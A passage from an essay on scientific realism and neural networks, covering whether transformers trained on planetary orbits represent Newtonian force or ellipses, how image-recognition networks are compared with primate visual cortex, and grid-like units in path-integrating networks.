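which is zero if every copy gives both inputs the same output and negative otherwise. If the network generalized from the state, the pairs that score high for it would be the ones that score high for the simple model. They mostly weren't. The network often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in similar ones.

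Vafa and colleagues found a similar result in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks almost always chose legal moves, but when the researchers fine-tuned one to output the whole board, it often produced an incorrect board with the same legal next moves as the real one. Training had rewarded it only for predicting the next move, and it seems to have represented little beyond what that required.

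### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues next tested whether the network could predict forces. By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass *m*<sub>1</sub> and a star of mass *m*<sub>2</sub> is proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1 percent of the points along the orbits of our solar system and had it predict the rest. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which made the masses irrelevant. The network needed only the direction of the Sun and the inverse-square rule, but its predictions were poor.

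They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They gave its predictions for other systems to a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, a method known as symbolic regression. They did this for five samples of 1,000 predictions each:

| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*<sub>2</sub>) |
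| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*<sub>1</sub>)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*<sub>1</sub>) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*<sup>*m*<sub>2</sub></sup>)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them leave out distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. But the samples were drawn at random from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network produced all the predictions. More likely, the predictions followed no simple formula, and the program found a different bad fit each time.

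As a control, they predicted each force by averaging the forces in the two training examples whose true states were most similar. The same program then recovered Newton's law from all five samples. The training examples were therefore enough for a method that compares planets by their states. But averaging two neighbors involves no physics, so a network could also have passed this test without representing any law.

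The control had an unfair advantage because it received the planet's mass. The network could not have worked this out from the positions, since a small planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their motions reveal the masses. The formula for that network's predictions was *m*<sub>1</sub>/*e*<sup>*r*</sup>, which is still wrong, so missing masses are probably not the main reason for the failure.

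### What fine-tuning can destroy

Fine-tuning changes a network, so it may itself cause a bad result. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that it did so in the orbit experiment. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to read the force from its internal activity. On systems outside the range of the training data, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for the same kind of probe applied directly to the positions. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict forces, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation was 0.05.

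In their replication, Internò and colleagues fine-tuned the network only on data from systems whose star had the same mass as the Sun. They found that training on such uniform data had weakened the network's information about speed and distance. Uniform data cannot fully explain the original result, because the larger force test used stars of many different masses. The probe's readings were also off by about 25 percent on average, and the formula that fitted them contained a 1/*r*² term plus a leftover term that should not be there.

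Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova badly. A linear probe read the gas's energy from one of them with an average error of 140 percent. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18 percent, evidently because the network learned about the energy during the test.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force, labeled only as outcomes, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. These models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so failing to apply a law to a new task doesn't show that a model contains no trace of it.

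A more recent experiment suggests that the network's design matters too. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained nearly identical transformers and fine-tuned each on 25 force values per orbit. They scored the predicted directions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The plain network averaged 0.34. A version that used positions relative to the star, and had an extra training objective about how its internal activity changes over time, averaged 0.54. That score is still poor, and it comes from a single training run.

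### Forces or ellipses

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the original failure to how the network received positions. The network treated the 7,000 possible values of a coordinate as separate symbols, like words, so at the start of training neighboring values were no more alike than distant ones. The trained network had only partly learned which values lie close together. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from its symbols with an *R*² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clumps. An inverse-square force depends on distance, so a network with such an imprecise representation of distance could hardly calculate it.

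They therefore trained new transformers on coordinates entered as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to correct for such errors. The task was also simpler than the original one, with a single planet and a star whose mass never changed.

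Next they varied how many earlier positions the network could use, which is called its context. Two positions are enough in Newton's mechanics if the time step Δ*t* is short:

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* **r**(*t*)/*r*(*t*)³ × Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term, which is the gravitational force per unit of the planet's mass multiplied by Δ*t*², bends the path toward the star. A network with a context of two can get the bend right only by calculating something close to the force.

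With more positions, a network can instead work out which ellipse the planet is on and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the ellipse's long and short axes and for a vector that gives its orientation and eccentricity. They compared the scores with those for force:

| Context | *R*² for force | *R*² for the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
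| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

So the better predictor represented the geometry of the orbit more precisely than the force that produces it. Using the whole orbit helps because small errors in two consecutive positions can cause a large error in the speed calculated from them. In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at a speed of 1, and the time step is 0.2. If each position is off by 0.01, the calculated speed can be off by 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, or 10 percent. A hundred positions determine the ellipse much more precisely.

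The networks differ only in degree, since each also carried a good deal of information about the other quantity. The researchers also supplied an important part of the answer. They chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's law relates a planet's acceleration to its present position. Someone studying an unknown law would not know how much of the past to leave out, and choosing the context that gave the best predictions would have led to the ellipses.

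Christou and colleagues found another case where a network's predictions became more accurate but less consistent with a physical law. They added a component to one of their networks that calculates the relative positions and motion of pairs of bodies. This cut the error in predicted positions by about two-thirds, but the planets' angular momentum, which should stay constant under Kepler's law of equal areas, drifted more than before.

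### What a probe can and cannot show

Liu and colleagues' scores for forces and ellipses all come from probes. A successful probe shows that a quantity can be read from a network's activity. Belinkov (2021) emphasizes in *Probing Classifiers* that this does not show that the network uses the quantity. The information may be left over from an earlier step and have no effect on the output.

The probe may also compute part of its answer itself rather than read it from the network. Keeping the probe linear limits this problem but does not remove it. Belinkov describes two further checks. Researchers can train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels to see how much it memorizes, and they can apply it to an untrained network, whose random activity often carries a surprising amount of information. The second check matters here because the star's mass never changes in Liu and colleagues' data,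 so the force depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input. Some of the probe's score might therefore come from generic calculations on that position that even an untrained network could perform.

Harding (2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to argue, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, that an internal representation must carry information that the network uses and that it must be possible, in principle, for the representation to be wrong. An ordinary probe tests only whether the information is present.

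Two studies show this difference. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the activity that corresponds to the objects changed the network's answer, although probes could read little about the count there. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from that activity, but replacing it no longer changed the answer. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) built a model of a cart balancing a pole that held the exact state but used a faulty rule for predicting the next one. Probes read the state perfectly (*R*² = 1), but the model's predictions were wrong.

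Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by changing the internal activity that seems to carry it and observing the output. *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) reports such a test on Walrus, a large network that simulates physical systems such as fluids. Adding or subtracting a pattern of activity that corresponded to swirling motion could make vortices appear or disappear. The equivalent test for orbits would be to alter the activity from which a probe decodes force and see whether the predicted path changes accordingly. If it did, we would have good reason to call that activity an internal representation of force.

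### How each side would describe the networks

A scientific realist can say that Liu and colleagues' long-context network predicts well because it correctly represents the planets' orbits as ellipses. In that sense, it supports the argument that a successful network probably represents its subject accurately. But a network can be right about an orbit's shape without being right about its cause. A selective realist would add that these predictions did not require forces, so their success is no reason to think that the network represents forces. On this view, Vafa and colleagues' result is not very surprising, because they tested for Newton's variables rather than ellipses.

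If a network's success in predicting the path of a lone planet doesn't support belief in forces, neither does an astronomer's. The evidence for Newton's force therefore has to come from cases where simple ellipses fail, such as Neptune's pull on Uranus. I think realists should accept this, since they already give such cases the most weight.

A structural realist should like the inductive bias probe, because it tests only whether the network relates orbits to one another as Newton's mechanics does. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted very well without having that structure, so the structural realist has to find some other structure to explain its success. The ellipse is the obvious candidate, though nobody showed that this network had learned it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, both networks seem to have captured real structure. For a lone planet, the ellipse and the force are interchangeable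 descriptions, because one can calculate the force from the ellipse, the planet's position and the star's mass. This is no longer true when a second planet pulls on the first, and the structural realist cannot tell from success with lone planets which description to believe.

An instrumentalist would say that Vafa and colleagues' network is a good tool for predicting positions and a bad one for predicting forces, and that there is nothing more to explain. The simulation that produced its training data never calculated a force, so predicting the data did not require one. For long-range forecasts, the instrumentalist would pick Liu and colleagues' longer-context network. A constructive empiricist could go further and believe in the ellipses, which are observable in van Fraassen's sense, while remaining neutral about the force.

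But an instrumentalist also wants to know when a tool will stop working. Suppose a spacecraft fires its engine halfway around its orbit. A network that continues the old ellipse will mispredict the new path, while one that works from the last two positions could become accurate again soon after the engine stops. Liu and colleagues speculate that the two kinds of network would differ in this way in unfamiliar situations. If they are right, even someone who cares only about prediction has reason to find out what a network represents.

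## Image-recognition networks as models of the visual system

Some neural networks trained only to recognize objects in photographs also predict how neurons in a monkey's brain respond to the same photographs. Researchers who study simulated orbits can compare a network with a known law. Nobody knows the corresponding rules for the brain, but researchers can compare the network's internal activity with recordings from the brain.

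Most of the recordings come from the ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas that primates use to recognize objects. Signals pass from V1, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to complex shapes and whole objects.

### How to compute brain predictivity

Researchers show the same images to an animal and a network. For each image they record how strongly a neuron fires, averaged over several showings, and how active each unit is in one of the network's layers. They then look for a weighted sum of the unit activities *z* that comes close to the neuron's response *y*:

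*ŷ* = *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + …

A layer can have more units than there are images, so an unrestricted fit could reproduce every response exactly, noise included. Researchers therefore usually choose the weights that minimize

Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² + *α* Σ*w*²

where the second term penalizes large weights. They keep the fitted weights fixed, predict the responses to held-out images, and correlate the predictions with the measured responses.

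Suppose a layer has two units, and the fit for one neuron is 10 + 20*z*<sub>1</sub> + 10*z*<sub>2</sub> spikes per second. Four held-out images might give these results:

| Image | *z*<sub>1</sub> | *z*<sub>2</sub> | Predicted response | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Both sets of responses average 25. Multiplying each prediction's difference from 25 by the matching measurement's difference and adding the products gives 225 − 25 − 25 + 225 = 400. The squared differences add up to 500 for each set, so the correlation is 400/500 = 0.8.

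Even a perfect model would usually score below 1, because a neuron fires somewhat differently each time the animal sees the same image. The best correlation a model could achieve with such noisy data is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, researchers can split the repeated showings into two halves, average each half, and correlate the averages. If that correlation is *ρ*, a common estimate of the ceiling, which Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, examine along with several others, is

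√(2*ρ*/(1 + *ρ*))

The fraction corrects for each half containing only half the data. The square root is needed because a perfect prediction, unlike a second set of measurements, has no noise. If *ρ* is 0.6, the fraction is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87. The neuron's brain predictivity is then 0.8/0.87 = 0.92. Squaring this gives 0.85, so the model captures about 85 percent of the variance that any model could explain.

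Errors in the ceiling can change the score considerably. Maier and colleagues find that the usual methods underestimate the ceiling in various settings, such as when an animal's responses change between showings. If the true ceiling in this example were 0.95, the score would be 0.84 instead of 0.92. They also mention the common mistake of leaving out the square root. Here that would mean dividing 0.8 by 0.75, which gives 1.07, even though a perfect score is 1.

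A high score is partly novel prediction and partly accommodation. The engineers who trained the network used no brain recordings, but the researchers fitted the map to the same neurons whose responses they then predicted. The linear maps in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) had 230 million adjustable parameters on average. With that many, a map can pick out anything in the network that happens to vary with a neuron's activity.

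Testing on held-out images is a weak check on this if they resemble the images used for fitting. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to predict brain scans of people watching films. The organizers fitted a simple baseline model mostly to scans of people watching the sitcom *Friends*. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.20 with the scans for a held-out season of *Friends*, but only 0.09 for unfamiliar kinds of film.

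### Does better recognition still bring better predictions?

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared many networks with recordings from macaque monkeys. The networks that recognized objects best also tended to best predict the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The top network explained about half of the explainable variance, far more than earlier models had. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that Yamins's group also found that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. This suggested that the need to recognize objects had shaped that part of the brain.

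Brain-Score, a website launched in 2018, ranks networks by how well they match the results of dozens of neural and behavioral experiments. Anyone can submit a network, and the site tests it on data the submitters can't see.

For a while, engineers who built better image-recognition systems also improved models of the brain without trying to. Linsley and colleagues argue that this has stopped. On Brain-Score, networks got better at predicting IT neurons until they reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognizes objects more accurately than people do, predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019.

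Linsley and colleagues think the newer networks rely on different features than people do. They asked people to mark the parts of a photograph that matter for recognizing the object, and calculated which parts most affected each network's answer. As networks became more accurate, the two sets of parts at first matched better, then much worse. Some of the most accurate networks relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the features people had marked, the networks predicted IT neurons better.

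Gokce and colleagues tested more than 600 networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Brain predictivity rose with the amount of training and with accuracy, then leveled off instead of declining. Most of their networks came from a controlled series that varied network size and amount of training, while Linsley and colleagues mainly used networks that engineers had built over a decade by many different methods. Both studies suggest that greater accuracy now brings little or no improvement in brain predictivity, but they leave it unclear whether greater accuracy reduces it.

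Larger networks may keep getting closer to primates' behavior after their predictions of neural activity stop improving. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025) describes this result in its summary of an earlier study from Gokce and colleagues' laboratory.

Current scores depend heavily on the kind of recording. With linear maps, Gokce and colleagues report about 0.80 for a large set of electrode recordings from macaques, 0.69 for one set of human brain scans, and 0.25 for one set of scalp-electrode recordings. Fitting the map to more images raised the scores more than anything else they varied, so a low score may reflect too little data rather than a poor network. Training the networks partly on brain recordings also helped a little, raising one network's average score from 0.529 to 0.535, but that network's accuracy at recognizing objects fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent.

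### Different networks with the same score

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should count as brain-like only if it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. On the most widely used recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, networks already predict a monkey's neurons about 90 percent as well as another monkey's neurons do.

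Very different networks can predict brain activity about equally well. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, tested 47 networks on brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. The networks that did best included one trained to fill in missing parts of videos, one trained to match pictures with captions, and one trained to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene. For most brain regions, several networks were effectively tied for first, and with linear maps the best ones predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did.

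This is another case of underdetermination. If networks with different designs and training predict brain activity equally well, their scores are no reason to prefer one design to another. Gokce and colleagues found that a network modeled on the brain's anatomy did well with little training, but standard designs caught up as training increased.

Höfling and colleagues then applied a stricter test. They measured how well activity in one region of a person's brain, such as V1, predicts activity in every visual region of another person's brain. The resulting profile for V1 is much the same from person to person. A layer that works like V1 should have a similar profile, but many of the top-ranked layers did not. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a high score may be enough to make a network a good tool for predicting brain activity, but that claiming it computes as the brain does requires more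 evidence.

Running the test backward also makes it harder. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used the activity of macaque IT neurons to predict the activity of units in networks. They showed the monkeys and the networks 1,320 images of things like bears, faces and cars, according to York University's *Rethinking brain like artificial intelligence* (2026). Networks that predicted the neurons well contained many units that the neurons could not predict. Ordinary brain predictivity can't detect these units. If a unit responds to watermarks and IT neurons do not, the fitted map gives that unit a weight near zero, and the network's score doesn't fall.

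### Controlling neurons with designed images

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to control the activity of neurons as well as predict it. They first fitted a map from the network to recording sites in area V4 of macaques. They then kept both the network and the map fixed and changed the image. Starting from a random pattern, a program calculated how the predicted response *ŷ* would change with each pixel *p*, replaced *p* with *p* + *η* ∂*ŷ*/∂*p*, and repeated this many times. Engineers train a network in much the same way, but they adjust its weights instead of the images.

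The finished images looked like strange textures. When the monkeys saw them, the target sites typically fired about 40 percent more than they had for any of the natural images. The researchers also tried to make one site fire strongly while keeping its neighbors quiet. This was harder, but it partly worked, even for sites that respond to the same region of the visual field.

This is much stronger evidence than a high score on held-out photographs. The designed images were unlike the ones used to fit the map, so the network could not have succeeded just by recognizing familiar cases, as AlphaFold 3 often seems to do with binding sites. The researchers also intervened on the neurons' input, so they were not relying on features that happen to occur together in ordinary photographs.

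The philosopher Ian Hacking held that interventions are the best reason to be a realist. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described an experiment in which physicists sprayed a small metal ball with electrons or positrons to change its electric charge. He concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". His view, called entity realism, is that we should believe in unobservable things when we can use them to produce effects in something else, even if we doubt our theories about them.

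Entity realism says little about the open question of whether the network processes images as the brain does. Nobody doubts that the network and the neurons exist. Bashivan and colleagues manipulated light to produce effects in a brain, and they used the network as a model to plan the intervention. Hacking pointed out that experimenters who use electrons may rely on different and even incompatible models of them, depending on the job. On his view, the success of Bashivan and colleagues is compatible with treating the network as an instrument.

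A realist can still draw the narrower conclusion that, to produce these images, the network and map together must have been roughly right about which patterns of light make a given site fire, including patterns that monkeys never normally see. They didn't have to be right about the steps in between, because a network with quite different layers but the same predicted responses would have produced the same images.

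Hacking's criterion fits experiments better when scientists use neurons as tools. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model guides electrical stimulation of the brain and the stimulation changes what the animals do. If that works reliably, we have good reason to think that the stimulated activity helps cause visual behavior, but it would not show whether the model's steps correspond to the brain's.

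### The case that networks explain vision

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that some of these networks explain how the visual system works. They accept the idea behind Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, that a model explains when its parts correspond to parts of the mechanism, but they think the correspondence can be fairly abstract.

Cao and Yamins start from the fact that brains differ. No neuron in one monkey is the exact counterpart of a neuron in another, and the two may not even have the same number of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Neuroscientists nevertheless say that both monkeys recognize objects by the same mechanism. To compare them, researchers have to map a whole population of neurons in one animal onto a population in the other, for instance by weighted sums. Cao and Yamins argue that it would be unreasonable to hold a model to a stricter standard. In their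 view, if a network takes in images, performs the task, and has layers that map onto brain areas as well as another animal's brain areas would, then it describes the mechanism at the level that all these brains share.

Cao and Yamins also respond to the objection that nobody can understand a network with millions of weights. They argue that we can understand why the network uses the features it does, because these result from the general design, task and learning rule that someone chose. By analogy, IT neurons respond as they do because evolution and experience had to produce a system that recognizes objects. Cao and Yamins add that a harder task has fewer solutions, so two systems that both perform a hard task are more likely to be alike.

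The argument about individual brains is good, but it depends on choosing the right kind of map, because almost any rich model will pass if the map is too flexible. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes to find the strictest class of maps that still works between animals, and then to use it in both directions between animal and model. This would turn Cao and Yamins's idea into a demanding test. The ties that Höfling and colleagues found suggest that the test is too easy with ordinary linear maps.

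Cao and Yamins could welcome those ties. If many different networks end up with similar representations because the task allows few others, the task explains the representations, and the differences between the networks don't matter. However, Linsley and colleagues' most accurate networks seem to have become less like the brain. If a harder task leaves fewer solutions, these networks do not seem to be approaching the brain's solution.

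Evidence about the layers is also mixed. Researchers often report that a network's early layers best predict early visual areas and its later layers best predict later ones. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, describe a more direct test by Sexton and Love, who fed recorded brain activity into a network to see whether it could still classify the objects. Activity from early visual areas worked only when fed into a late layer, but it should have worked in an early one if the layers matched the brain's stages. Even where the representations match, brains and networks may learn them differently. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues looked in the brain for signs of the error signals that train networks. The order and location of these signs did not fit, so the researchers think brains and networks probably learn by different mechanisms.

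Colaço and colleagues, including Craver, think that whether networks explain vision is too broad a question to answer. A network might explain why recognition happens in stages without explaining how children learn to see. A modeler can claim that the brain has the same stages but not that it learns by the same rule. This is sensible, but modelers then have to say in advance which parts of a network they take literally, as Hodgkin and Huxley did for their own model.

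### The case against

In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues published *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, which argues that the high scores are misleading because the networks do not see as people do. Their examples include:

- **Texture:** Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people picked either the shape or the texture, they picked the shape about 96 percent of the time. A standard network did so only 22 percent of the time.
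- **Adversarial images:** someone can change a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice nothing, and a network will call it a gibbon.
- **Single pixels:** if every training photograph of an airplane has a colored dot in a certain place, a network may learn to look for the dot and ignore the airplane. People rarely notice it.
- **Relations between parts:** people readily notice a change in how an object's parts are arranged, but networks are much less sensitive to it.
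- **Noise:** networks can memorize arbitrary labels for pictures of random static, which people find almost impossible.

Bowers and colleagues attribute the misleading scores to how researchers test the networks. In ordinary photographs, things shaped like cats also have fur. A network that responds to fur can therefore predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the shape of a cat, and more photographs of the same kind will not reveal the difference. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to run controlled experiments like those psychologists use, which change one factor, such as texture, while holding the others fixed. Researchers tested AlphaFold 3 in a similar way when they altered the binding sites of proteins.

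The article drew 29 published commentaries. One of them, *Neural networks, AI, and the goals of modeling* (2023), agreed that people have confused the networks' ability to predict with an ability to explain. Others defended the networks. DiCarlo and colleagues answered that a scientific model of vision must be able to predict what will happen for any image, which few of the theories psychologists favor can do. They suggested turning the psychologists' experiments into further tests on a common scale. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so a failure counts only against the network that failed.

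Later networks support this second reply to some extent. In 2023 researchers at Google reported that a network with 22 billion weights chose shape over texture 87 percent of the time, so texture bias is not a fixed property of neural networks. But anyone who holds that no single failure counts against the whole approach must also accept that no single success supports it. The general policy of explaining the planets' motions with epicycles had the same weakness.

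In their response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that neural networks would play an important part in modeling human vision. They still objected to how researchers measure the correspondence between networks and people, and to what they saw as hype.

The dispute has continued over particular confounds. In 2024 Gaurav Malhotra and Bowers argued that networks predict IT neurons largely because both respond to image backgrounds. Feather and colleagues reply that IT neurons carry information about more than an object's category, so a good model should capture their response to backgrounds too. This is a fair point about modeling IT, but it is less help to someone who wants to use the score as evidence that a network recognizes objects as the brain does.

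### Affirming the consequent

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to the reasoning itself. They find that researchers often argue, in effect, like this:

1. If a model correlates with human behavior or brain activity, it does what people do.
2. This model correlates with human brain activity.
3. So it does what people do.

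The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin say that nobody really believes the first premise. When a network misclassifies the altered panda, researchers could conclude that it does not do what people do, and so, by the same premise, that it does not correlate with human data. Instead they say that the network needs more work. The plausible premise is the converse, that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with human data. But that premise and the correlation do not imply that the model does what people do. Inferring this anyway is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it must have rained because the street is wet.

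They illustrate the mistake with two identical-looking mantelpiece clocks, one containing clockwork and the other a microchip. Both tell the right time, but nobody could learn how the clockwork works by studying the chip.

Brain predictivity compares the insides of two systems, so it is more like opening both clocks, but the insides can match in this way even when the mechanisms differ. The hour wheel in the clockwork turns half a degree every minute. If the chip counts the minutes since twelve o'clock, multiplying its count by 0.5 gives the exact angle of the wheel. This linear map is perfect and also works in reverse, although one clock has gears and the other has transistors. The map shows that both clocks keep track of the time. Cao and Yamins could reply that the clocks also share a mechanism at a more abstract level, because each counts the ticks of something that oscillates regularly.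 That is true of most clocks, but the map alone does not show it.

A realist can also reply that scientists are not trying to give a deductive proof. The no-miracles argument would be a fallacy too if it were meant as a deductive proof, but realists usually present it as an inference to the best explanation. Guest and Martin accept that such inferences have the same logical form as affirming the consequent. They doubt that the method works here, because it requires good explanations to choose from, and neuroscientists may not have any yet.

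One explanation for why a network predicts neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex well is that it processes images in the same way as the brain. Another is that both respond to the same regularities in photographs, but by different steps. A third is that the network has so many features that a flexible map from features to neural responses can fit almost any neuron. The third explanation does not account for why Bashivan and colleagues' images worked so well, because a map that had merely exploited chance correlations would probably have failed on such unusual images. The first is harder to defend because very different networks predict the neurons equally well, and they can't all process images as the brain does if they process them differently from one another.

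The second explanation therefore seems the best of the three, at least for now. Inference to the best explanation does justify a conclusion without fallacy, but a weaker one than many researchers have drawn. It supports the claim that networks and brains pick up some of the same information about images, and it leaves open how either does so.

### Does prediction cost understanding?

Critics of these models often complain that neuroscientists are replacing one black box with another. Thompson illustrates the worry in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* with an example from hearing. Researchers used to build models to test specific ideas, such as that neurons respond to a combination of pitch and timing. A trained network may predict the neurons' responses better than any of those models, but until someone works out which features it uses,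 nobody understands either the network or the neurons.

Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that this is a real trade-off. One of the cases is about reading intended arm movements from the brain's motor cortex. For nearly three decades, researchers used a model in which each neuron has a preferred direction *θ*<sub>0</sub> and fires at a rate of roughly

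*b* + *k* cos(*θ* − *θ*<sub>0</sub>)

when the animal means to move its arm in direction *θ*. Anyone who knows this formula can see without calculating that a neuron that prefers rightward movements will fire least for leftward ones and at its middle rate *b* for movements straight up. Chirimuuta borrows a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, on which scientists find a theory intelligible if they can tell roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations. The cosine model meets it, although researchers now think its assumptions are false. Newer networks decode movements more accurately, but nobody can anticipate what they will do without running them. Even if someone wrote out their equations, there would be too many terms to follow.

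Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that this confuses understanding a model with understanding the brain. They accept that accurate models may be harder to understand. But neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and a difficult model can help with that once someone has analyzed it. By their definition, understanding something means being able to predict it roughly, answer many questions about it, and know how to control it. Bashivan and colleagues' experiment is clearly progress on control.

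The two kinds of understanding are distinct but not independent. Thompson points out that, for de Regt, scientists have to understand a theory before they can use it to understand anything else. Bashivan and colleagues could control V4 without being able to say what their images had in common, so control can come well before the other abilities. But what counts as intelligible changes as people develop better methods and get used to new ideas. Thompson also warns that a preference for simple models could lead scientists away from the truth if the truth is complicated.

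Work on the retina suggests that the analysis can succeed. Linsley and colleagues describe networks that researchers trained to predict the output of a salamander's retina. The networks were accurate, and by examining their units the researchers found new explanations for some puzzling responses, such as the way the retina anticipates where a moving object is going. The retina is much simpler than IT, though, and nobody has yet analyzed a large image-recognition network in enough detail to explain object recognition this way.

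## Trained networks and grid cells in the brain's navigation system

Image-recognition networks predict the activity of neurons only after researchers fit a map from many units to each neuron. In 2018, two groups reported a more direct match in the brain's navigation system. When they trained networks to track position, some single units became active in patterns that resembled those of neurons called grid cells. This suggested that the brain has grid cells because the task calls for them. But in 2022, critics retrained thousands of networks and found that the patterns depended mostly on how the researchers had chosen to train the networks.

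### Grid cells and path integration

A grid cell fires whenever an animal reaches any corner of an imaginary triangular lattice that covers the floor. Researchers also call the pattern hexagonal, because each corner has six nearest neighbors. Torkel Hafting and colleagues discovered grid cells in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex, which is connected to the hippocampus. The hippocampus contains place cells, which each fire in one or a few places. Grid cells form groups called modules, in which the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. A rodent has a handful of modules with different spacings.

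Path integration means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements, as sailors do by dead reckoning. If **x** is the position and **v** the velocity, then after a short time Δ*t*

**x**(*t* + Δ*t*) = **x**(*t*) + **v**(*t*)Δ*t*

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why a grid module suits this task. If one cell is active and the animal moves ten centimeters north, the next active cell should be the one whose lattice lies ten centimeters farther north. This is true at every point of the lattice, so the same connections between cells work everywhere. One module cannot distinguish places that are a whole lattice spacing apart, but several modules with different spacings can. On a line, for example, two modules with spacings of 3 and 4 units together distinguish 12 positions.

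Animal experiments indicate that grid cells probably help with path integration. Dorrell and Whittington describe one in which removing a receptor from part of the brain in mice disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells, and the mice got worse at path integration. Clark and colleagues, in *Anchoring of grid fields selectively enhances localisation by path integration*, also found that grid cells encoded position better when animals did well on tasks that require path integration. Researchers disagree about whether the need for path integration explains the cells' lattice pattern.

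### The 2018 findings

Both groups used recurrent networks, which can keep a running estimate because their activity at each step feeds into the next. The network receives a simulated animal's velocity at each step and learns to output some description of the animal's position. Researchers then map where in the arena each unit is active and calculate a grid score, which is high if the map looks much the same when rotated by 60 degrees.

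Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, found grid-like units and others that were active near walls or in stripes. They suggested that such cells may be "a natural solution for representing space efficiently". Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind made a stronger claim in *Nature*, writing that grid-like patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) quote this claim in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*.

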